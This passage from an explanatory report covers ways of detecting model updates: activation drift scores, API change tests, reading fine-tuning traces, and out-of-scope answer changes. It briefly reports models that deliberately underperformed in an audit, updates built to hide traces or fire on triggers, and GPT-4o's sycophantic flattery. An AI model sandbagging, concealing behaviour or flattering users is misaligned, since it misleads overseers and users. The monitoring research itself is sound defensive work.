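The bias also makes drift scores too low when the reference set is small. Suppose the activations are random Gaussian vectors and an update replaces a share $s$ of their variance with fresh noise. With unlimited prompts, $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ would equal $s$. By the same kind of calculation as before, ordinary CKA with $N$ prompts gives about $sN/(d+N)$, which for $d = 8192$ is 2.4% of $s$ at 200 prompts and 20% at 2,000. Enlarging the reference set from 200 to 2,000 prompts would therefore raise the drift score about eightfold for the same two models. Rounding noise that is independent between prompts shrinks by the same factor, so a drift score can be fairly compared with a noise floor measured on the same prompts, but not with a threshold taken from a reference set of a different size.

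Real activations are less extreme. Tang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, at layer 18. CKA between each base model and its tuned version averaged 0.843, or 0.801 after debiasing. Debiasing therefore raised the drift score from 0.157 to 0.199, so ordinary CKA had understated the drift by about a fifth.

Even after debiasing, the score has no absolute meaning. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B, a model it does not derive from. In a separate comparison of the seven base models with one another, debiased CKA averaged 0.69, and it averaged 0.46 when the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones. Two models that have learned nothing can therefore score far above zero on real prompts, so a raw value is hard to interpret without such comparisons.

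Relative distance has no such bias, because the calculation treats each prompt separately. The distance between mean activations is biased in the opposite direction. Random movements cancel only partly in a small sample, leaving a remainder that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

### What the average hides

The mean can hide a few changed prompts, as in the earlier example with ten Korean prompts, and so can some other summaries. For example, an update might move five of 1,000 prompts by a relative distance of 0.8 while the other 995 stay at a noise level of 0.01.

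| Summary of the 1,000 distances | Unchanged model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 99th percentile | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Root mean square | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Mean of the ten largest | 0.010 | 0.405 |
| Maximum | 0.010 | 0.800 |

The 99th percentile stays at 0.01 because it leaves out the ten largest values, which include all five that changed. The mean rises by 40%, but a team would notice that only if the noise were very steady, and a different batch size or set of kernels could plausibly move the mean as much. Of the three summaries a team might consider first, only the maximum shows the change clearly.

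The same thing happens with real models. Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers of a kind that typically scores above 0.9 on CKA. Yet on a similarity measure that scores each image separately, an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two models in a pair also disagreed most often about the images with the lowest scores.

That measure compares row $i$ of the two tables of dot products:

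$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j K'^{\,2}_{ij}}}.$$

It shows whether prompt $i$ has kept its position relative to all the others. Like CKA, it ignores a rotation shared by all the activations. But a prompt's value depends on which other prompts are in the set, while its relative distance does not.

CKA can also exaggerate a change in a single prompt's activation. Klabunde and colleagues warn that disturbing one input's activation can strongly affect the score. For example, suppose 1,000 activations are all perpendicular to one another, 999 of length 1 and one of length 6. If an update shortens the long one to length 1 and changes nothing else, CKA falls from 1 to 0.68, while the mean relative distance is only 0.0008. The long activation has so much influence because its squared length enters the table and CKA squares the entries again.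 A large CKA drift can therefore come from one unusual prompt, which is another reason to look at the individual values.

### False alarms

Watching the largest values can cause false alarms, because noise varies from prompt to prompt and the maximum for an unchanged model will be well above the typical value. Suppose a team flags any prompt whose distance exceeds a level that noise alone passes once in 1,000 readings. With 1,000 prompts and independent noise, an unchanged model then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at each layer. To reduce that chance to 1%, the team needs a level that noise passes only about once in 100,000 readings. Estimating such a level directly takes at least a hundred runs of the baseline against itself.

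A simpler method is to apply the earlier noise-floor rule to the maximum, and raise an alarm only when the update's maximum exceeds that of every baseline run. An update that changes nothing will then trigger the alarm one time in 20 with 19 baseline runs, and one time in 100 with 99.

It takes less work to keep the one-in-1,000 level and raise an alarm only if at least five prompts pass it. False alarms then fall to about 0.4% per layer if the noise is independent between prompts, and the rule still catches the update in the table. But it would often miss an update that moved only two or three prompts, and it would raise a false alarm if one change of kernel disturbed many prompts at once.

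Many real updates probably move at least one prompt well beyond the noise, so a pass mark based on the maximum alone would fail too many updates to be useful. The largest values are more useful for choosing which prompts' answers someone should read, which in the example above means five. The mean is still worth reporting because it picks up small movements shared by many prompts. If every distance rose from 0.010 to 0.012, the mean would rise by a fifth, but the change in the maximum would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between runs.

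## Do updates show up on prompts unrelated to what they changed?

In the last example, the reference set included the five prompts that the update changed. If they had been missing, even the maximum drift would have looked normal, as long as activations on the other 995 prompts did not change. After ordinary fine-tuning, those activations usually do change a little, because different prompts share much of the network's computation. Drift metrics therefore usually miss less than the algebra of null spaces would allow.

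How much this helps depends on what a team wants to know. A one-letter prompt is often enough to detect that a model has changed. Learning what the update taught the model is harder, and has worked best when all the training data shared one theme. Finding the inputs on which the new behaviour matters is harder still, because activation changes on unrelated text may not show which inputs those are.

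### A one-letter reference set

Customers usually reach a commercial language model through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns text. They cannot see activations, and the provider may change the model without telling them. But some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to build a very cheap test for changes to the model.

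The test sends the prompt "x" to the old and the new version several times each and asks for a single token of output. For each token $i$ that appears in the results, it averages the log probabilities from each version, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and computes the mean gap over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Because log probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, $S$ is above zero even for an unchanged model. To estimate this noise from the same data, the test pools all the samples, splits them at random many times and recomputes $S$ for each split. It reports a change if random splits rarely produce an $S$ as large as the original one.

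To see how small a change the test could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some for between one and 512 steps on real chat conversations, and altered others with LoRA fine-tuning, deleted weights or random noise. With ten samples per version, the test reached an AUC of 0.915 overall, meaning that a changed model usually gave a larger $S$ than an unchanged one. Even one step of ordinary fine-tuning was detectable. Using a 33-token prompt instead of the single letter improved the AUC by only about one point. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would have cost $332 a year to run every hour, compared with $0.14 for the single letter.

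LoRA was much harder to detect. In a small Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights by a distance of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning ($1.3 \times 10^{-5}$). All these runs used a very low learning rate, so longer or more aggressive LoRA training should be easier to detect.

This evidence concerns outputs, but part of it also applies to activations. If the log probabilities change after an update that leaves the model's final step the same, the top-layer activation must have changed too. A drift score computed on "x" at the top layer would then be above zero, but it might not exceed the noise floor, because the test averages ten samples per version while a drift check often runs each model once.

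Chauvin and colleagues also ran their test every hour for more than four months on 189 live endpoints (each one model at one provider). They flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

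Nobody has confirmed these changes. Chauvin and colleagues name four providers that were asked about them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. New hardware or serving software can also trigger an alert. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider changed the tokenizer and not the model.

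### Which prompts react most

Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. For the rest, an outside tester sees only the tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) identifies the prompts that are most sensitive to model changes when only tokens are visible. These are *border inputs*, prompts on which two or more tokens tie for most likely.

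The case of two tokens shows why a tie matters. Suppose the model's scores for its two leading tokens, before it converts them to probabilities, differ by $g$. At temperature $\tau$, a setting that controls how random the choice is, the model picks the leading token with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

An update that changes the gap by a small amount $\epsilon$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\epsilon/\tau$. A single sample has variance $p(1-p)$, so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

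$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2}{\tau^2}.$$

If the two tokens are exactly tied, $p = 1/2$ and the ratio is $\epsilon^2/4\tau^2$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If there is a gap $g$ between them, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/\tau}$, much faster than $\tau^2$, so the ratio goes to zero. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that raises the first token's logit by 0.05 relative to the second's breaks a tie and raises the first token's probability from 50% to 99.3%. With an initial gap of 1, the model would pick the same token practically every time before and after the update.

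The general result has the same form. For a weight change in direction $h$,

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z h,$$

where $J_z$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in the weights and $\Sigma(p)$ is the covariance of the sampled token. At a tie, this grows without limit for almost every direction $h$. The exceptions are directions that move the tied scores equally. A random change has no chance of hitting one exactly, but someone designing an update could aim for one, much as a knowledge editor can aim for the null space of a sample.

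Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and run-to-run noise produce many in practice. Chauvin and colleagues find them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that return different answers. With five such prompts and three samples of each, their method reached an AUC of 0.90 across altered versions of nine models, while the best competing token-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. Their method's AUC was 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

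They then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one, Together AI had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, which matched a public changelog. This confirmation is useful because the 37 earlier cases were unconfirmed, but replacing the whole model is a much larger change than a typical update.

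Border inputs for one model hardly predicted those for another, so a tester has to search again for each model. They would probably not improve an activation drift score either. A tie turns a small shift in scores into a visible change of token, but it does not make the activations move any further. A team that can read activations directly has no need for this magnification. It would do better to look for prompts whose activations respond strongly to changes in the weights. (Both points are inferences, since Chauvin and colleagues worked only with outputs.)

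### Reading the theme of an update

An alarm on "x" gives no hint of what the new model has learned. Activations can supply one. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues tried to identify the training objective of 33 fine-tuned models by running them on text that had nothing to do with it. They made the comparison across seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models fell into four groups:

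- Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, typically 40,000 of them. One set, for example, gave wrong tips for baking cakes.
- Six had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and this training had also made them misbehave more generally.
- Six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it.
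- One had trained only on sequences of numbers, which nevertheless gave it a preference for cats.

Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, starts with 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus. It runs both models on the first five tokens of each text, records the activations at the middle layer and averages the differences at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right).$$

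The length of this vector is the distance between mean activations described in the first section, measured at one position. Minder and colleagues interpreted the vector's direction in three ways.

The simplest technique is the logit lens, which passes $\bar\delta_j$ through the model's final step as if it were a top-layer activation and lists the tokens it makes most likely. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and see which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at every position while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, using the largest scale that still gives coherent text.

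The results can be surprisingly easy to interpret. For the model trained on numbers, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The steered model also mentioned cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the different kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training data.

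To check that they were not reading too much into these lists, Minder and colleagues gave them and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the training objective. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second agent had only the models' ordinary answers but could send more prompts. A separate model graded each description against the true objective from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

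| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation readings therefore missed the broad objective of only three models. Even when it identified the topic, however, it usually did not find the details. For example, it might report that a model had trained on baking advice without identifying which baking facts were false.

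Other researchers have since adopted the same basic test. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that turns activation differences into sentences, and it uses only neutral prompts that never mention the hidden word or elicit the behaviour. Anything the system recovers therefore has to come from the activations.

### Readable does not mean large

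These results are not drift scores, because Minder and colleagues rescaled $\bar\delta_j$ to the length of a typical activation before reading it, so a tiny shift could be as readable as a large one. Averaging over 10,000 texts also removes most of the noise. Suppose rounding moves each activation by 1% of its length, in a direction that varies independently from text to text, and an update shifts every activation by 0.1% in the same direction. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the noise to 0.01%, a tenth of the shift, while averaging over 100 texts reduces it only to 0.1%, the same size as the shift. The update would raise the mean relative distance only from 1% to about 1.005%.

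A narrow update can leave a readable trace on unrelated text and still produce a drift score indistinguishable from noise. A team can reduce the risk of missing such an update by running many short texts and averaging the difference vectors before measuring the length of the result. This takes little compute, since five tokens from each of 10,000 texts is only 50,000 tokens.

Token position also matters. Minder and colleagues examined positions up to the 128th token and found that later ones generally carried less information about the training objective, though they still carried some. A drift check that records only the last token of long prompts may therefore measure activations where the trace of training is weaker. Many models place the same start marker before every text. The activation at that first position cannot depend on the text that follows, so any drift there is the same for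 every reference set.

### Why one theme leaves a trace everywhere

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing "cake" on every input. The training data contain no text on which this would raise the loss.

They tested the idea by removing the trace from the fine-tuned model while it ran. At each position, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the baseline model's value and left the rest alone:

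$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting ordinary text. This happened in the Qwen and Llama models tested. In Gemma, prediction of the training data got worse, but prediction of ordinary text also got slightly worse. Replacing other directions in Gemma did similar damage, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations so far that inserting any old values was disruptive. The overfitting account has good support in two models and partial support in the third. All these tests used models trained on false facts.

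The one-layer calculation from earlier suggests how the shift could reach unrelated text. In plain gradient descent, the weight change is roughly

$$D = -\eta\sum_i g_i k_i^{\top},$$

where $k_i$ is the layer's input for training token $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that all inputs, in training and outside it, share a common component $m$ and are otherwise perpendicular to one another. A reference input $k$ then moves by

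$$Dk = -\eta\sum_i (k_i\cdot k)\,g_i = -\eta\,\lVert m\rVert^2\sum_i g_i .$$

The result does not depend on $k$, so every reference text receives the same shift. If all the examples push the output towards one theme, their gradients add up. If the data are varied, they largely cancel. (This is a simplified sketch and not part of the study. Real inputs overlap in more complicated ways.)

### When the trace fades

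The sketch also suggests that adding ordinary text to the training data should shrink the trace. Once a constant shift towards cakes makes ordinary text harder to predict, the gradients from that text counteract the shift. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents.

Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of samples and documents, no agent reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. With two ordinary samples per document, steering with the difference vector had almost no effect. The smallest addition removed the trace from the Llama model entirely, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Qwen and Gemma lost most of the trace but kept much more of the false belief. This combination is worrying for a drift check because the update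 still does what its developer intended but is harder to detect on unrelated text.

The method finds even less after broad training. When Minder and colleagues applied it to ordinary chat tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to answer requests of all kinds, they found little or no trace. Vision-language models adapted to a particular domain showed an intermediate amount. Yet chat tuning clearly moves activations. Tang and colleagues found a debiased CKA drift of about 0.2 between base and instruction-tuned models, but this drift has no single theme that a list of tokens could show.

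A narrow change can still be detected when the comparison also includes an earlier, broad one. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared the original pretrained model with a version tuned for chat and then trained on a false fact. The false fact's trace was weaker than before, but the agent identified the objective about as well. A team that has lost a model's immediate predecessor may therefore still learn something by comparing the model with an older version.

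The failure at a 1:1 mix is partly due to the reading method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' output scores instead of their activations. At each position in a set of unrelated texts, it listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared most often across the lists. It used the same kind of agent and mixed in the same proportions of ordinary text. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every proportion, including two ordinary samples per training document, and agents that used its lists earned better grades.

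Kocher and colleagues attribute this to the unlikely tokens. The model may never output "cake" when given an unrelated text, but its score for the word can still rise from very low to slightly less low. This is encouraging for drift metrics, because if scores on unrelated text changed, the top-layer activations very probably changed too, even in models where Minder and colleagues' agents found nothing. However, Kocher and colleagues did not measure how far those activations moved, so an ordinary drift score could still have missed the change.

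### From a theme to the inputs that matter

Even a clear trace has to be interpreted, because it can reflect the format of the training data as well as its subject. Kocher and colleagues used a second technique to sort the boosted tokens into groups for a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. One group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the synthetic training documents had headings in capitals. Someone reading only the third group would have learned nothing about the false facts.

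Biases that appear only in certain contexts are harder to find. On models that other researchers had deliberately given many hidden biases, a single pass of Kocher and colleagues' method found tokens related to roughly a third of them, which is a useful start for an auditor who has no idea what to look for. General web text was enough for most of the models they studied, but a multilingual corpus also revealed behaviours that depended on the language of the request.

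So unrelated text can show that a model learned something about medicine, but not that its answers changed only in Korean. The team still has to run Korean medical prompts to find that out and to judge whether the new answers are worse. People find this difficult even when they know something is wrong. In an auditing exercise that Kocher and colleagues cite, a team examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and classified only one correctly.

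A team can use a trace to decide where to look next. If the most boosted tokens concern medicine, the team can add medical prompts in several languages and formats and compare the two models' answers. Agents can also search for such prompts automatically. If no theme emerges, the model's behaviour may still have changed, because varied training data can weaken the trace while leaving the new behaviour largely intact. A developer can also train a model to leave no trace, or make its behaviour depend on a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies variants of the Activation Difference Lens to this problem.

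## How often do ordinary updates change behaviour where no one intended it?

Most developers have no reason to hide what an update does. They want to improve answers to medical questions, for example, and leave everything else the same. Usama and Qadir found that, on their two main models, updates trained on a single subject or rule changed between 8% and 33% of answers to questions outside that subject or rule. These percentages are for changes in answers, not activations, so we can only infer what they imply for drift scores.

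### Declaring the region first

In this design, a developer declares the update's intended scope before training, for instance "medical questions", and records a hash of the declaration, a short fingerprint that would expose any later edit. Without this step, the developer could wait for the results, define the scope to include everything that had changed, and report no out-of-scope change.

Call the declared region $E$ and the two models' answers to a query $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$. The rate of out-of-scope change is

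$$\lambda = P\big(d_0(x)\neq d_1(x)\;\big|\;x\notin E\big).$$

Computing it takes only the two models' answers, so nobody needs to know which answers are correct.

The queries came from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification items in eleven domains, including medicine, law, science, common sense and news topics. Usama and Qadir set aside 30% of the pool for use before and during training, and most figures for the updates rest on 11,945 of the remaining queries. A model's answer is the option letter with the highest probability after the words "The correct option is". This avoids the randomness of sampling, but rounding noise remains. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with different batches, 0.71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% of those from Llama-3.1-8B changed, almost all on queries where two options were nearly tied.

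They used LoRA to train several updates, including these three:

- a medical update, on 2,000 medical exam questions
- a legal update, on 2,000 questions about court rulings
- a policy update, on 2,000 news articles, which moved everything filed under Science/Technology to Business, as a company might when it reorganises its categories

The table gives the results of one training run for each:

| Update | Region's share of queries | Answers changed inside | Answers changed outside | Share of all changes that fell inside |
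|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Across all their runs of this kind, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were inside the declared region. These shares are low partly because the regions were small. In the medical rows, an update that changed answers at the same rate everywhere would have 18.4% of its changes inside the region. The medical and legal updates had about 1.4 to 2.2 times the share expected from such a uniform update. The policy update did no better than a uniform one on Qwen, and on Llama it changed answers more often outside its region than inside. The rate of change outside the region is easier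 to interpret, and for the Qwen medical update it was 14 times the noise floor.

Few of these changes came from numerical noise. Usama and Qadir repeated the count using only queries on which the baseline's first choice led by enough that rerunning the unchanged model almost never altered the answer. The rate for the Qwen medical update fell only from 9.9% to 8.6%. Less certain answers were still much more likely to change than confident ones.

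### Why accuracy did not reveal it

The Qwen medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points. A team that saw only this number would probably conclude that the update had helped slightly and otherwise left the model unchanged.

But 7.7% of the answers outside the region had switched between right and wrong. Given the net gain, this means that for every 1,000 such questions, the update corrected about 44 answers and made about 33 wrong. About 22 more changed from one wrong answer to another. The gains and losses nearly cancel in the average, but a user whose legal question is among the 33 now gets a wrong answer instead of a right one. Across the medical and legal updates on both models, net accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7% to 13% of answers switched between right and wrong.

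Relative distance counts every movement as positive, so it would not cancel an improvement against a loss in this way. But neither relative distance nor $\lambda$ can distinguish the 44 answers that were corrected from the 33 that became wrong.

### Other updates

The training method and learning rate affect how many out-of-scope answers change. Full fine-tuning of Qwen on the medical data changed 6.1% of these answers at the lowest learning rate and 12.7% at the highest. For the policy update on Llama, the share rose from 22.7% to 71.0% over the same range of learning rates. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, changed 9.0% for the Qwen medical update and 34.1% for the Qwen policy update. Reinforcement learning on the answer letter tended to change fewer answers than LoRA training on labelled answers, but its results varied a lot between runs. Two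 such runs of the Qwen policy update that differed only in random seed changed 19.7% and 8.6%.

Unintended changes were not always rarer in larger models. The medical update changed between 8.4% and 9.9% of out-of-scope answers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and between 6.9% and 7.5% in the 72-billion one. For the policy update, the share did not fall steadily with size. It was between 16.3% and 21.8% at 7 billion parameters, between 6.9% and 9.9% at 32 billion, and between 13.8% and 15.1% at 72 billion.

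Usama and Qadir also tested ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama that other developers had published. These changed between 6% and 14% of the answers, while net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. A version adapted to Russian changed 14.1% of the answers to questions in English. One trained to call software functions changed 11.5%, and one trained to stop refusing requests changed 6.1%.

The published models are closer to ordinary practice than updates trained for an experiment, but their figures are harder to interpret. Their developers had not declared a region of intended change, so the count covers all the queries and may include intended changes. Two of the ten are medical models, which ought to answer some medical questions differently. Some of the ten also normally reason at length before answering, but the test required them to answer immediately with a letter.

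### A rule about letters

The policy update had its intended effect, raising the share of Science/Technology articles filed under Business by 83 percentage points on both models. But about 90% of the answers it changed were unrelated to news classification, and accuracy on queries outside that task fell by 10.5 points on Qwen and 11.0 on Llama.

The cause was the order of the options. The news dataset always lists Business as option C and Science/Technology as option D. The developer wanted the model to learn "file technology news under Business", but the training examples fit the rule "answer C where you would have answered D" equally well. Outside news, 82% to 84% of the changed answers moved to C, and none moved to D. A model that follows this rule will tend to get a law question wrong when the correct answer is D.

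Usama and Qadir then shuffled the options separately for each training example, so that the letters no longer revealed the topic. The update still produced the intended change, but accuracy no longer fell. Out-of-scope change dropped from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, so the fixed order accounts for nearly two thirds of the original out-of-scope change. The remaining change is close to that from the medical and legal updates and is still more than ten times the noise floor.

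Testing on more news articles would not have exposed the mistake, because both rules give the same answers as long as the options stay in the usual order. They give different answers on news questions with shuffled options and on questions about anything else. A drift check has the same problem if all its reference prompts are news articles in the training format. The activations would move, but the developer would expect this on those prompts and have no reason to suspect that the model had learned the wrong rule.

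### Divergence from the baseline

Across 256 trained variants of six models, one quantity closely tracked the rate of out-of-scope change. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the updated model's probabilities $p_1$ have moved from the baseline's $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)=\sum_y p_0(y)\,\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}.$$

The sum runs over the option letters $y$. Usama and Qadir averaged it over the queries outside the declared region and compared it with $\lambda$. The rank correlation was 0.94, so a variant that diverged more than another on these queries had nearly always changed more answers too.

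Some connection is inevitable. Suppose the baseline's favourite option leads the runner-up by a probability gap $g$. For another option to win, the favourite's probability must fall and the other's must rise by at least $g$ between them. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this movement into a minimum divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)\;\geq\;\frac{g^2}{2}.$$

If the baseline gives its first choice 60% probability and its second 30%, the answer can change only if the divergence reaches 0.045. If the split is 51% to 49%, a divergence of 0.0002 may be enough. In a typical variant, the answer changed for about half of the queries whose divergence reached the required level.

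The correlation of 0.94 is less surprising than it looks, because both quantities come from the same probabilities on the same queries. As a fairer test, the divergence was also measured on the 30% of queries set aside earlier, and it still predicted the change on the main queries with a rank correlation of 0.92. Among variants that changed fewer than 6% of out-of-scope answers, however, the correlation was only 0.74 when the divergence was measured on the main queries and 0.59 when it was measured on the set-aside ones. A careful team will mostly be choosing among updates like these, so the average divergence will be less useful to it.

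The separate queries were a random sample of the same pool. Other prompts may be much less informative, as an attempted remedy shows. Usama and Qadir added a penalty during training that discouraged the model from diverging from the baseline on ordinary chat text. Out-of-scope change hardly improved:

| Update | Without the penalty | With a penalty on chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 8.4% |
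| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 30.0% |

Penalising divergence on the training prompts was also unreliable. In reinforcement learning, a penalty 25 times stronger than usual cut the spread of the Llama policy update from 27.3% to 8.3% with one random seed but raised it from 19.2% to 24.4% with another. A penalty on unlabelled multiple-choice prompts, which had the same format as the test queries, worked much better.

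A team can't avoid the reference set problem by measuring output probabilities instead of activations. The Llama policy update changed 30% of the multiple-choice answers, though its training included a penalty meant to keep the divergence small on chat text. If the penalty worked, a KL check on chat text would have passed the update.

### Other formats

Multiple-choice questions can miss changes as well. In one experiment, the team trained models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, rewarding a correct final number. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen changed 0.8% of its multiple-choice answers outside mathematics, barely more than the 0.7% noise floor. But 8.9% of its short written answers to factual questions changed in substance, compared with 5.2% when the original model was rerun with a different batch size.

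The gap was much wider in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which had more to learn from the training. The update changed 3.4% of its multiple-choice answers and 36.3% of its written factual answers, for which the noise floor was 5.9%. A check based on multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the update's effect, even though nobody designed the update to evade detection.

Decisions on unsafe requests changed much less often. After the medical update, the models switched between refusing and complying on 1.4% to 2.1% of 720 unsafe prompts, against a noise floor of 0.3% to 1.0%. Most of these prompts are blatantly unsafe, and both baselines refused more than 95% of them, so few decisions were close to begin with.

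In open-ended chat, noise makes small changes almost impossible to measure. Rerunning each unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's, because one different word early in a long response can change what follows. The medical, legal and policy updates altered the substance of 40% to 51% of responses. Another language model judged whether the substance of a written answer had changed, and Usama and Qadir did not check its judgements against human ones.

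The headline rates therefore cover short decisions on benchmark questions in one prompt format. They don't estimate how many requests an update would affect in a real service, where people mostly don't send multiple-choice questions.

### What changed answers imply about activations

The LoRA updates left the model's final step untouched, so the earlier argument about log probabilities applies here too. Nearly every changed answer in the table implies a changed top-layer activation on that query. (This and the rest of the argument are inferences, since the study recorded no activations.)

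A changed answer does not show how far the activation moved. A small movement can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, and the final step responds much more strongly to some directions than to others. For answers where the baseline had a clear lead, the probabilities shifted more than rounding normally causes. That makes a visible activation shift more likely on those queries, but it does not establish that the relative distance exceeded Khatri's 0.5% to 1.3%. The activation can also change when the answer stays the same, because an update can shift the probabilities on a confident question without bringing another option close to winning.

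A broad reference set should usually include some prompts on which an ordinary update has changed the model's behaviour. The Qwen medical update changed about one out-of-scope answer in ten, and Usama and Qadir found changes in most of the domains they tested. A random sample of 100 such queries would yield about ten changed answers, and the chance of it yielding none is less than one in 10,000. The risk of missing a change or misjudging its size is greater when the reference set leaves out a whole format, as in the mathematics example, or when a team uses the size of the drift on one kind of prompt to estimate the change on another.

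### Cases from deployed models

Deployed models provide some examples, though the developers' accounts don't mention activation drift. In one, a habit spread beyond the setting in which the model learned it. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward used to train it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only under that personality, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports, so a third of the mentions came from other modes, though some of those would have occurred anyway. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* shows goblins and gremlins becoming more common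 again in that model. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in its fine-tuning data, so the habit probably persisted partly because it got into later training material.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had more serious effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

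OpenAI's checks before release all tested behaviour. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and in a trial on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

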